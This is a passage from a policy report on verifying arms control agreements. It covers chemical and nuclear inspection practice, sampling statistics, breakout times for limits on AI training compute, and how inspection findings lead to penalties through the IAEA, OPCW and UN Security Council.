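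INF monitoring at the gates ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, but Americans stayed at Votkinsk longer under START. START also made each side share telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. With few exceptions, the testing state had to broadcast these measurements unencrypted and hand over recordings, along with the information needed to interpret them. Telemetry helps a rival work out how much weight a missile can carry and how many warheads it can release, but not how many missiles exist. New START reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year and let the testing state choose which ones.

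### Why access that reassures also reveals

Coe and Vaynman's explanation for the rarity of arms control has five steps:

1. Arming is expensive. It took about 2.2% of world output in 2016, so two rivals could both gain from a deal that preserved the balance between them and saved the money.
2. Fear of secret cheating does not rule out such a deal, because a state can let its rival look.
3. Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unprofitable. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
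4. Inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement, such as weak defences. They must not learn so much that their government would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. This is the security requirement.
5. If a state's own satellites and spies cannot provide enough transparency, a deal is possible only when some level of access meets both requirements.

Their model makes the transparency requirement precise. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state will comply if

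[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which a cheat would forfeit, G is the gain from having the new weapon compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, k = 0.5 and G = 25, monitoring has to catch about 11% of unfinished attempts. If G doubles to 50, the figure rises to about 39%.

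The security requirement limits how much access the state can give inspectors. If it can safely tolerate only enough inspection to catch cheating 30% of the time, the deal with the larger temptation to cheat fails, even though both sides would prefer it to an arms race. Without the security requirement, a deal is possible in the model however great the temptation, because the state can accept more inspection until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

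Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without requiring inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the years of construction in open shipyards. They reached no such agreement on armies and air forces. France wanted inspectors, but Britain feared that they would reveal how low its stocks had fallen, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

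The United States and the Soviet Union changed their positions on inspection during the INF negotiations. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, Washington proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. Outside experts who usually favoured arms control worried about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". The second round produced a treaty that gave inspectors access to far fewer places and put a sensor at one factory gate.

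Iraq is the most disputed case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office. The office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam Hussein, who feared that inspections would help his American-backed opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Many analysts have thought that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for this and much against it.

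Others give less weight to secrecy. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the order the United States defends, and that these opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. But Coe and Vaynman already assume opposed interests in their model, and enemies can still gain by avoiding the cost of an arms race. The objection is stronger if one side expects to win the race. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a bargain before espionage becomes the main obstacle, and doubts that they are today.

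Older research blamed domestic politics for blocking arms control agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements because inspections thorough enough to satisfy them would expose too much. Their INF evidence does not settle the matter, because Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspection after deciding that the military was mainly protecting its own bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The leaders' view of the secrets changed, though the secrets' actual value may not have. This makes it hard to measure how severe the trade-off between thorough inspection and secrecy is before a deal exists.

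The theory is convincing about which weapons states limit and what monitoring they accept, but less conclusive about how often secrecy prevents agreement. The arms races in the three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending secrecy caused. The basic model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman think occasional errors would not change the main result, though frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain.

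AI training looks like a difficult case on this theory, because inspectors would need to learn what a cluster had been computing, which is what its owner most wants to keep private. Better analytical tools may not help. Daley expects AI to make inspectors better at detecting breaches, but also better at inferring information unrelated to breaches.

### Protecting secrets in a chemical plant

The OPCW's visits to British companies illustrate the usual protections. The government accepts each inspector by name in advance, and its officials check passports at the airport and compare the team's equipment with an approved list. A routine team usually has two to four people, and two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down stay with it throughout. Vetting the inspectors and their equipment makes it harder to send a spy or bring in a hidden recorder, but the power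 to refuse inspectors also lets a host shape the team, as Iran has done with the IAEA by refusing Americans.

The company may then manage access, according to the UK government, by removing unrelated papers, logging off computers and limiting how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It can also cover displays or equipment unrelated to the inspection, which is known as shrouding. The government advises firms to use these measures sparingly because something hidden might have been relevant, and routine use would arouse suspicion and lead to more requests for information.

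Under random selective access, inspectors choose one building, filing cabinet or set of documents to examine instead of seeing them all. The company may redact unrelated secrets from the chosen documents. Because the inspectors choose, the company cannot know in advance where to remove evidence. The inspectors may still pick a place that holds no evidence of a violation, and the chance of that depends on how many places they can open.

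The protections continue after the tour. If inspectors want a chemical sample, plant staff take it while they watch, and the analysis normally happens on site. The team locks and seals its workroom whenever it leaves. Within 24 hours of finishing, it shows the company a draft report, and the company can point out errors or commercially sensitive passages. British officials then check that the team has erased its hard drives and is not taking documents without the company's consent. As a result, analysts cannot return to the raw evidence if a new suspicion arises.

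Inspectors may seek only information that the inspection requires, and OPCW staff may see commercial secrets only if they need them for their work. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes unauthorised disclosure a crime, with narrow exceptions. Inspectors have diplomatic immunity under the Chemical Weapons Convention unless the OPCW's director-general waives it, so the threat of prosecution is weaker for them. Prosecution also cannot restore the secrecy of an industrial process once it has leaked.

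A company must still prove compliance. If it withholds records or access that inspectors need, they may record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every member of the convention that the country is not complying. The company can also face prosecution under the same act. Britain receives about ten inspections a year, and most pass without incident. This is good evidence that inspectors can do their job at declared plants while protecting commercial secrets when the government wants the visit to succeed, but much weaker evidence that they could do so at a military site when the government does not want it to succeed.

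### Instruments that answer one question

Another way to protect a secret is to have a machine examine the item and report only whether it complies. Coe and Vaynman write that the sensor planned for Votkinsk would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one. Daley describes a similar idea for AI chips, which could use cryptography to confirm how they had been used without disclosing the training process.

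Such an instrument moves the problem of trust from the inspectors to the device. The host must believe that it records nothing extra, and the other side must believe that the host has not rigged it or learned to fool it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials at Votkinsk had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, equipment and operating procedures. They were still raising objections after American experts had declared it ready. A simple answer also gives inspectors little information to work with if they suspect that the machine is wrong.

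A neutral inspectorate can play the same role by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state has complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle eliminate the trade-off. But the inspected state may fear that foreign spies have joined the inspectorate's staff, as CIA officers reportedly did in Iraq, and its rival may suspect the inspectorate of suppressing evidence.

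## How much inspection is enough

Under random selective access, inspectors open only a few of many filing cabinets, so they may miss the one that matters. The same risk arises at any site with too many items to check individually, and a standard formula gives the probability of a miss.

Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 AI chips, but its operator has moved some of them to a secret site and left substitutes, such as dead or counterfeit cards, in their places. If *r* of the *N* declared chips are substitutes and inspectors check *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one substitute is

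P = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose *n* chips from *N*. The fraction is the share of those choices that include only genuine chips, so it is the chance that the inspectors find nothing wrong.

If 100 of the 10,000 chips are substitutes, inspectors must check about 294 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If there are 10 substitutes, they must check about 2,590, more than a quarter of the chips. If there is only one, they must check 9,500.

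A bigger site needs hardly any more checks if the share of substitutes stays the same. If 1% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site are substitutes, 298 checks are enough. But a violator needs a certain number of chips for a forbidden training run, whatever the size of the site. If the operator has replaced only 100 of the 100,000 chips, inspectors need about 2,950 checks.

The IAEA uses a simpler approximation, n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the risk the agency will accept of missing the violation, and D is the fewest items a violator could falsify to get enough material for a weapon. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact formula saves at most three checks in any case relevant to safeguards. For the 100 substitutes, the approximation gives 296 checks instead of 294.

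*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a reactor with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A violator who wants 75 kg must replace 15 of them with dummies. Inspectors can reach the 50% chance of detection that the IAEA seeks for this material by checking five assemblies at random, and the site fails the inspection if even one item fails.

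The detection probability is the chance of catching a violation of a stated size if there is one. The chance that a site which passes is honest also depends on how likely cheating was beforehand. A clean sample doesn't prove that every item is genuine. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, tells inspectors of imported plants that sampling can show, with a known level of confidence, that the infestation is below some level, but can never prove that a pest is absent.

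### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from the whole site. If the operator can keep inspectors out of one hall and puts all the substitutes there, they will find none, however many chips they check elsewhere. An operator who learns early which chips will be checked can bring the real ones back before the inspection. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another facility during an inspection among the known ways to hide a diversion. At fuel fabrication plants, it responds with short-notice inspections on random dates. The plant operator reports its production data almost as soon as it generates them, so it has committed to its figures before it hears that inspectors are coming.

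The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a substitute chip when they check one. If their test detects only half of the substitutes examined, 294 checks give a detection chance of about 77%, and reaching 95% takes about 590. These figures hold only if the test misses substitutes at random. If every substitute passes for the same reason, repeating the test is useless and inspectors need a different one.

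Nuclear inspectors mix quick tests with precise ones, because a violator can empty a few containers or take a little from many. In an example from Geist, a fuel plant has 200 items of about 5 kg each. The agency's software recommends six quick checks that nuclear material is present, three measurements of how much there is, and one laboratory analysis.

A third assumption is that all the items are alike. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when some containers hold more than others, so a violator can take the fullest ones and falsify fewer items. The same problem arises in a data centre with several generations of chips, since an operator would remove the fastest. Inspectors can reduce the problem by sorting chips into groups of similar speed and sampling each group separately.

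### Significant quantities and timely detection

An inspectorate has to decide how large a violation it wants to catch and how soon. The IAEA's answer to the first is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Its answer to the second depends on the conversion time, an estimate of how long it takes to turn the material into metal weapon components. The IAEA gives these values:

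| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, in unused compounds such as oxides | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The significant quantity determines how many items inspectors check on a visit, as in the reactor example, and the conversion time determines how often they come. According to Geist, the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its detection normally matches the conversion time. Used fuel therefore needs checking at least every few months, and plutonium oxide every few weeks. A full stocktaking at the end of each accounting period is meant to detect gradual theft, and interim visits are meant to detect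 the sudden removal of a large amount.

The agency also aims for a higher chance of detection when the material is more dangerous. Its target is 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50% for less enriched uranium, and 20% when it checks seals on less enriched uranium. If a violation lasts, repeated visits make detection more likely, and five independent visits at 20% each give a combined chance of 67%. The agency may accept longer intervals between inspections in states where it has concluded that there are no undeclared activities, because a state without secret plants has nowhere to process stolen material quickly.

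The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the violator has already built the necessary plants and rehearsed the process with substitute materials. They are also planning targets, so they help only if inspectors can get in.

### Breakout time for a training run

Breakout time is the time a violator needs between starting a breach and obtaining the forbidden result. For a nuclear weapon it includes the conversion time, plus transport and final assembly. If other states want to stop the violator, and not merely punish it afterwards, they need

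time until the next check + time to confirm the finding + time to respond < breakout time

For a limit on AI training, the breakout time is roughly the time it takes to reach the forbidden amount of computation. Dividing the limit by the number of chips and by the speed of each gives this time. The calculation assumes that an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak. The first limit in the table, 10²⁴ FLOP, comes from a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The higher limits come from other proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares.

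| H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

Under the 10²⁴ limit, monthly visits would work well against a cluster of 16 chips. Inspectors would visit about 59 times during the run, and even a 5% chance of noticing it on each visit would give them a 95% chance overall. With 1,000 chips, the operator could start the run when the inspectors left and finish it just before they returned. Random dates would largely prevent this, but they would not help much against 100,000 chips, because the run would take seven hours and one surprise visit a month would have only about a 1% chance of falling within it.

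The IAEA must give 24 hours' notice for most visits under the Additional Protocol. With that much notice, an operator with 100,000 chips could finish three forbidden training runs before inspectors arrived. An operator with 10,000 chips could not finish a run in that time, but could stop it and delete the records. A chemical weapons challenge inspection can be delayed by five days, which would be long enough to start and finish a run on 10,000 chips.

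Large clusters therefore need continuous monitoring if the aim is to stop a run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the cost of monitoring rises roughly in proportion to how quickly it must detect violations. Going from monthly checks to one every seven hours would multiply the cost by about a hundred, so permanent instruments would have to do much of the work. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a combination of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power and network traffic. They expect this to be enough because inspectors could, as a last resort, have the whole facility switched off. But someone must have the authority to order a shutdown within hours. An alarm two hours into a seven-hour run leaves five hours to confirm the violation and decide what to do, and governments usually take much longer than that.

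Requiring approval before a run starts would reduce this time pressure. Baker and colleagues point out that detection speed would no longer matter if chips could not run without proof of compliance, though nobody has yet shown that such locks can withstand a determined state. A modest precedent is IAEA software that compares sensor data with the operator's declarations and notifies the operator when they match. The operator can then take a step that is hard to undo, such as welding shut a canister of used fuel.

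Inspectors could also accept late detection and make sure that the evidence lasts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips record occasional traces of the model they are training, so that inspectors could detect a violation by examining a random sample of chips after the run. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. If there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, about 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. At 1,000 inspections per person, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

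That estimate depends heavily on the limit. The number of inspections is roughly inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 2,300 inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million AI chips, which would double that figure. Shavit also guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because a trace from the first half of such a run would not prove a breach. Late detection is also harder to remedy than it is with nuclear material. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it back, but by the time they find a forbidden model, its owner may have copied it many times.

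All these times need updating for current hardware. The H100 dates from 2022, and if a newer chip does five times as much useful work, 1,000 of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days instead of 29. The times also depend on assumptions about how developers use the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 16 H100s would need two years for 10²⁴ FLOP, not five, because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Very large clusters, however, lose some efficiency in coordinating their chips, so seven hours is probably too short for 100,000 H100s. An inspection schedule fixed in days would soon be out of date, so an agreement could instead tie the schedule to the total computing speed of each site and recalculate it as owners install new chips.

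### False alarms and the tolerated level of doubt

Honest sites sometimes fail tests. A serial number may be unreadable, a power meter may drift, or a technician may have swapped a broken card without updating the register. If each chip check wrongly flags a genuine chip 1% of the time, the 294 checks in the first example will produce about three false alarms per visit. An honest site would then have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, the same as the chance of finding a substitute at a site with 100 of them. The 2,590 checks needed for the same chance of finding a substitute at a site with only 10 would produce about 26 false alarms. Inspectors can raise the detection rate by checking more items or by treating smaller discrepancies as suspicious, but both cause more disputes.

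The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability of its statistical tests at a small value, such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. Even then, many alarms can be false when cheating is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 inspections take place at a site with a real violation, and inspectors detect 90% of violations with a 1% false alarm rate, they will raise nine correct alarms and about ten false ones. An accused government can then truthfully say that about half of such accusations are wrong, whether or not it is guilty.

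Drawing a second sample can prevent many false alarms while barely reducing detection. Under a quality-control standard from ISO (2017), the international standards body, a batch passes if the first random sample contains no defects and fails if it contains two or more. If there is exactly one, the inspector draws a second sample, which must contain none. For the 10,000 chips, with a second sample of 294 and one false alarm per thousand checks, this rule cuts an honest site's chance of failing from 25% to 9%, while the chance of catching 100 substitutes stays at about 94%. A factory can discard a single defective item, but arms inspectors would also want an explanation for it.

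An agreement can state in advance how much doubt the parties will accept. For a limit on training, a natural unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre could prove compliance by accounting for enough of its chips' time that the remainder would be too small for a violation. At the speed assumed here, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which is the counterpart of the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so it could leave nearly 10% of them unexplained and still show that it had no room for a forbidden run that month. A site with 100,000 H100s would have to account for more than 99%.

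Even these allowances are too generous, because a violator could spread a run over several months or sites. The 10,000-chip site would have to account for more than 99% of its time over a year. Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of all computing could fall within the margin of error of some methods, especially those using power meters and similar sensors. A low training limit therefore requires either very accurate measurement or parties that tolerate more doubt than they may want to admit.

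The parties also need to agree on what happens after an unclear result. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then investigating the suspicious site more closely, and finally using methods that reveal more than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, the inspectors could demand that the owner switch off the chips during the investigation. The parties could also impose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state could not build up a serious violation out of many small ones that nobody could prove.

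There is time to try the mild steps first when breakout takes months, but when it takes seven hours, the chips may have to be switched off before anyone has asked for an explanation. An honest owner bears the cost of each mistaken shutdown. Switching off 100,000 H100s costs about $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates. If inspectors ran one test a day with a 1% false alarm rate, they would stop an honest site three or four times a year.

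## How a finding becomes a penalty that violators believe in

IAEA and OPCW inspectors report what they find but cannot punish anyone. Governments then vote on whether the findings amount to a breach and what to do about it, so a violator whom inspectors have caught can still escape punishment if its allies have enough votes.

### From the IAEA's inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the board finds a breach, it must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and must report the breach to the agency's members and to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that this process is automatic in theory, because the word "shall" in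 the statute makes each step a legal duty.

In practice the board can choose whether to make the finding, and it has to report only if it does. If it wants to avoid a confrontation, it can describe the facts and leave out the word "non-compliance", as it did in a resolution on North Korea in February 1993. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, notes that the word still has no accepted definition, and takes it to mean a breach serious enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement. By 2022 the agency had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

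Under the model safeguards agreement, the board may report a state even without proof that it is building a bomb, if the agency cannot confirm that all of the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Carlson would apply the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding, so diversion would have to be more likely than not. The agency would first have to take any reasonable explanation seriously. Carlson also counts a refusal to cooperate as a possible form of non-compliance. Otherwise, a state could protect itself by keeping out the inspectors who would collect the evidence.

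Most IAEA board decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and no member has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, MyJoyOnline reported. Russia and China voted against. The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, and Iran then failed for 12 months to remedy the breach, according to a resolution from the IAEA (2026). In September 2026 the board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to send the report, and Russia and China again opposed it (Al-Monitor, 2026). This was the first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). It came 15 months after the finding, and inspectors had no access to key Iranian sites for nearly all of that time.

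The agency's own penalties are mild. The board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members supplied. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These measures hardly affect a state that gets little from the agency.

Heavier penalties have to come from the Security Council, which can impose binding economic sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter or authorise force under Article 42. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Either Russia or China can therefore block new sanctions, although the two together could not stop the IAEA board from referring Iran to the Council.

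### Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

At the OPCW, the technical staff establish the facts and the 41-member Executive Council considers what they mean. The convention is vague about who finally decides that a member has broken it. According to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself, while others expected the council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the council has that power.

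The council decides matters of substance by two thirds of its whole membership, so 28 members must vote in favour and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A challenge inspection, however, goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it, so it is much easier to start an inspection than to act on its findings.

The penalties appear in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, which is Article XII of the treaty:

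1. The council asks the state to put matters right by a set date.
2. If the state fails to do so, the Conference of all the members may restrict or suspend its rights under the convention until it complies.
3. If a banned activity could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to the members.
4. In particularly grave cases, the Conference must bring the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

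The Conference first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide after a cooling-off period by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Members may ignore a recommendation for collective measures, so binding sanctions depend on the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto them.

| Body | Votes needed | Veto | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors (35 members) | Majority of those voting | No | Ending assistance and recalling equipment |
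| IAEA General Conference (all members) | Two thirds of those voting, after the board recommends it | No | Suspending membership rights |
| OPCW Executive Council (41 members) | 28 | No | Setting a deadline, recommending penalties or going to the UN |
| OPCW Conference (all members) | Consensus, or failing that two thirds of those voting | No | Suspending rights and recommending collective measures |
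| UN Security Council (15 members) | Nine | Yes, for five members | Binding sanctions or force |

In 2021, the Conference used Article XII to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. In the foreword to *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (Trapp and Tang, 2021), the organisation's former head, Ahmet Üzümcü, calls the move a "bold step". It may have been bold for the OPCW, but losing its vote there was unlikely to matter much to a government fighting a civil war.

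The United States, Russia and Libya were about to miss their final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. By the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed about 90% of its 28,000 tons and Russia about 60% of its 40,000. As *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) describes, members of the Conference set Article XII aside and made special arrangements for the work to continue. Iran objected that the American delay was "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" that belonged before the UN. Iran had a legal point, but the stocks were shrinking under inspection, and the United States and Russia had vetoes in the Security Council.

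### How snapback reversed the veto

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and other governments agreed to lift sanctions in return. If Iran later broke the deal, a Russian or Chinese veto could have stopped the Security Council from punishing it. The negotiators avoided this problem with snapback, a rule under which the old sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. It is in paragraphs 11 to 13 of resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015):

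1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is a significant failure to carry out the deal. It doesn't need a finding from the IAEA.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council fails to adopt that resolution, the provisions of six earlier resolutions, with all their sanctions, apply again after the thirtieth day. They stay lifted if the complaining state reports in time that the problem has been solved.

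Normally, a state's protector can veto a resolution that would impose sanctions. Under resolution 2231, Iran's protectors, Russia and China, instead needed the Council to pass a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it. A Russian or Chinese veto would only have helped to bring the sanctions back. Even without a veto, seven abstentions would have left the resolution one vote short of the nine it needed.

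Russia and China voted for this arrangement, which suggests that governments will sometimes give up the power to protect a partner if they do so in advance and within narrow limits. The limits here were very narrow, since the resolution states that the deal sets no precedent for other states, and the snapback rule was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Britain, France and Germany used the rule a few weeks before then.

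The design has drawbacks. It works only if there are sanctions to suspend. All of them return together, which is too severe a response to a small breach, so a government may hesitate to start the process. The resolution also records Iran's notice that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its side of the deal. Using the penalty could therefore end the extra inspections that the deal provided. Because one government's belief is enough to start the process, compliance does not fully protect a state from a partner that wants to leave the deal.

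### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought governments were giving too much attention to catching violators. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He put the problem to a wider audience in January 1961, during the test ban talks, in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "After Detection—What?".

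*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes and analyses Iklé's article. A violator may try to hide the breach, but it may also expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé went through the possible reactions and found most of them weak. He expected little from world opinion, partly because "memory is so short". The injured government might not want to risk its other policies over a breach that had already happened. Economic and political sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and Iklé doubted that they would work without military measures behind them.

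Iklé divided military responses into two types. Restorative measures bring back the balance that would have existed without the agreement. They deter poorly, because a cheat gains if undetected and is no worse off than before if caught. Iklé summed up the cheat's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Kennedy's decision to resume nuclear testing in 1961, after the Soviet Union ended the moratorium, was restorative.

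Punitive measures go further. For example, the responding state may build up its forces until the violator is worse off than if it had complied. Iklé thought such measures a better deterrent, but they require what he called a "double sacrifice" from the responding state, which must pay for the extra weapons and accept the risk of a more intense arms race. To be deterred, a potential violator has to believe in advance that its rival will do both.

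### When cheating does not pay

A short calculation makes the argument more precise. Suppose a state gains *G* from a breach that goes unpunished. Inspectors detect the breach with probability *p*, and other states punish a detected breach with probability *q*. Punishment removes the gain and costs the violator a further *L*. On average, the violator can expect

(1 − pq) × G − pq × L

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

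pq > G / (G + L)

If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 4, *pq* must exceed 0.2 for the violator to lose on average. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of breaches but other states punish only 20% of those they catch. Then *pq* is 0.18, and the violator still gains slightly on average. Even if inspectors caught every breach, the violator would break even, whereas raising *q* from 20% to 30% would make cheating clearly unprofitable without any improvement in inspection. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches and other states punish half of those, *pq* is 0.25 and the violator loses on average.

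The formula assumes that punishment takes away the gain, which is often impossible with knowledge, such as the results of a weapons test, or with an AI model that its owner has copied. If the violator keeps the gain, it can expect *G* − *pqL*, so deterrence requires

pqL > G

With the same gain and penalty, *pq* must now exceed 0.25, so catching half of all breaches and punishing half of those is no longer quite enough.

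A very large gain makes deterrence by penalty nearly impossible. If the gain is 100 and the penalty is still 4, *pq* must exceed 96%, so detection and punishment must each be about 98% certain. If the violator keeps the gain, no inspection system can deter it, because even certain punishment takes away only 4 of the 100. A government that expected lasting military dominance from a forbidden training run would see the choice roughly this way. Its rivals would have to stop the run before it finished or reduce the gain from completing it.

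Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, add the treatment of innocent states to the calculation. Let *x* be the chance that a state faces a response if it cheats, and *y* the chance that it is left alone if it complies. Give undetected cheating a value of 1 and a false accusation a value of 0. If being caught cheating is worth *A* and accepted compliance is worth *B*, the state will comply when

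x(1 − A) + yB > 1

With invented values of *A* = 0.2 and *B* = 0.7, the left side is about 1.15 when *x* is 0.6 and *y* is 0.95, so the state complies. If its rival then starts acting on weaker evidence, and this raises *x* to 0.7 but lowers *y* to 0.6, the left side falls to 0.98 and cheating becomes the better choice. The rival catches more cheats, but it also punishes so many innocent states that a state gains little by complying.

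These calculations simplify by treating a government as a single actor that compares average gains and losses. Deterrence also depends on the violator's own estimate of each probability. A penalty that other states intend to impose does not deter a violator that expects them to back down.

### Why detected breaches go unpunished

In *Safeguards Noncompliance*, Goldschmidt (2010) called the international response to breaches the weakest link in the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In this report's terms, the main problem is a low *q*. Powerful patrons are one reason, as the votes on Iran suggest. Trapp found that the OPCW had handled compliance problems well until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria. That case and the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, involved the interests of major powers, and the organisation's governing bodies became polarised. Members even argued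 about whether the OPCW could legally investigate who was responsible.

Punishment also hurts the states that carry it out. A government that imposes sanctions loses trade, while governments that do nothing share the benefit of a stronger treaty. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's, because a distant violator did not threaten them. Governments also rule out some responses. The United States was not going to answer Russian breaches of the biological weapons ban by rebuilding an arsenal it had given up in 1969.

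Governments may even prefer to keep a violation quiet. Declassified documents show that US leaders concealed some nuclear violations when they thought the violator's progress was irreversible and feared that publicity would lead other states to follow. In such cases, better inspections would not necessarily have led to more punishment, at least if the inspectors reported only to those leaders.

Ambiguous evidence gives reluctant governments a reason to wait. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many American allies, and Roberts thinks the episode damaged the credibility of later US accusations. Roberts also suspects that some governments find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment that would also hurt them. Better evidence will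 persuade governments that have real doubts, but those using doubt as an excuse can find another reason not to act.

Delay lowers *q* further because public anger fades and other issues take over. In 2009 an international commission on nuclear disarmament criticised the IAEA for taking nearly three years to report Iran in the first case. The commission wanted the agency to confine itself to technical judgments and leave the politics to the Security Council. A reply published by the Arms Control Association defended the IAEA's board, arguing that the statute requires it to make broader judgments. A pause can be sensible if the state uses it to correct the breach. But three years is far longer than a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components, and some of the training runs discussed earlier would take less than a day.

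### Making punishment more likely

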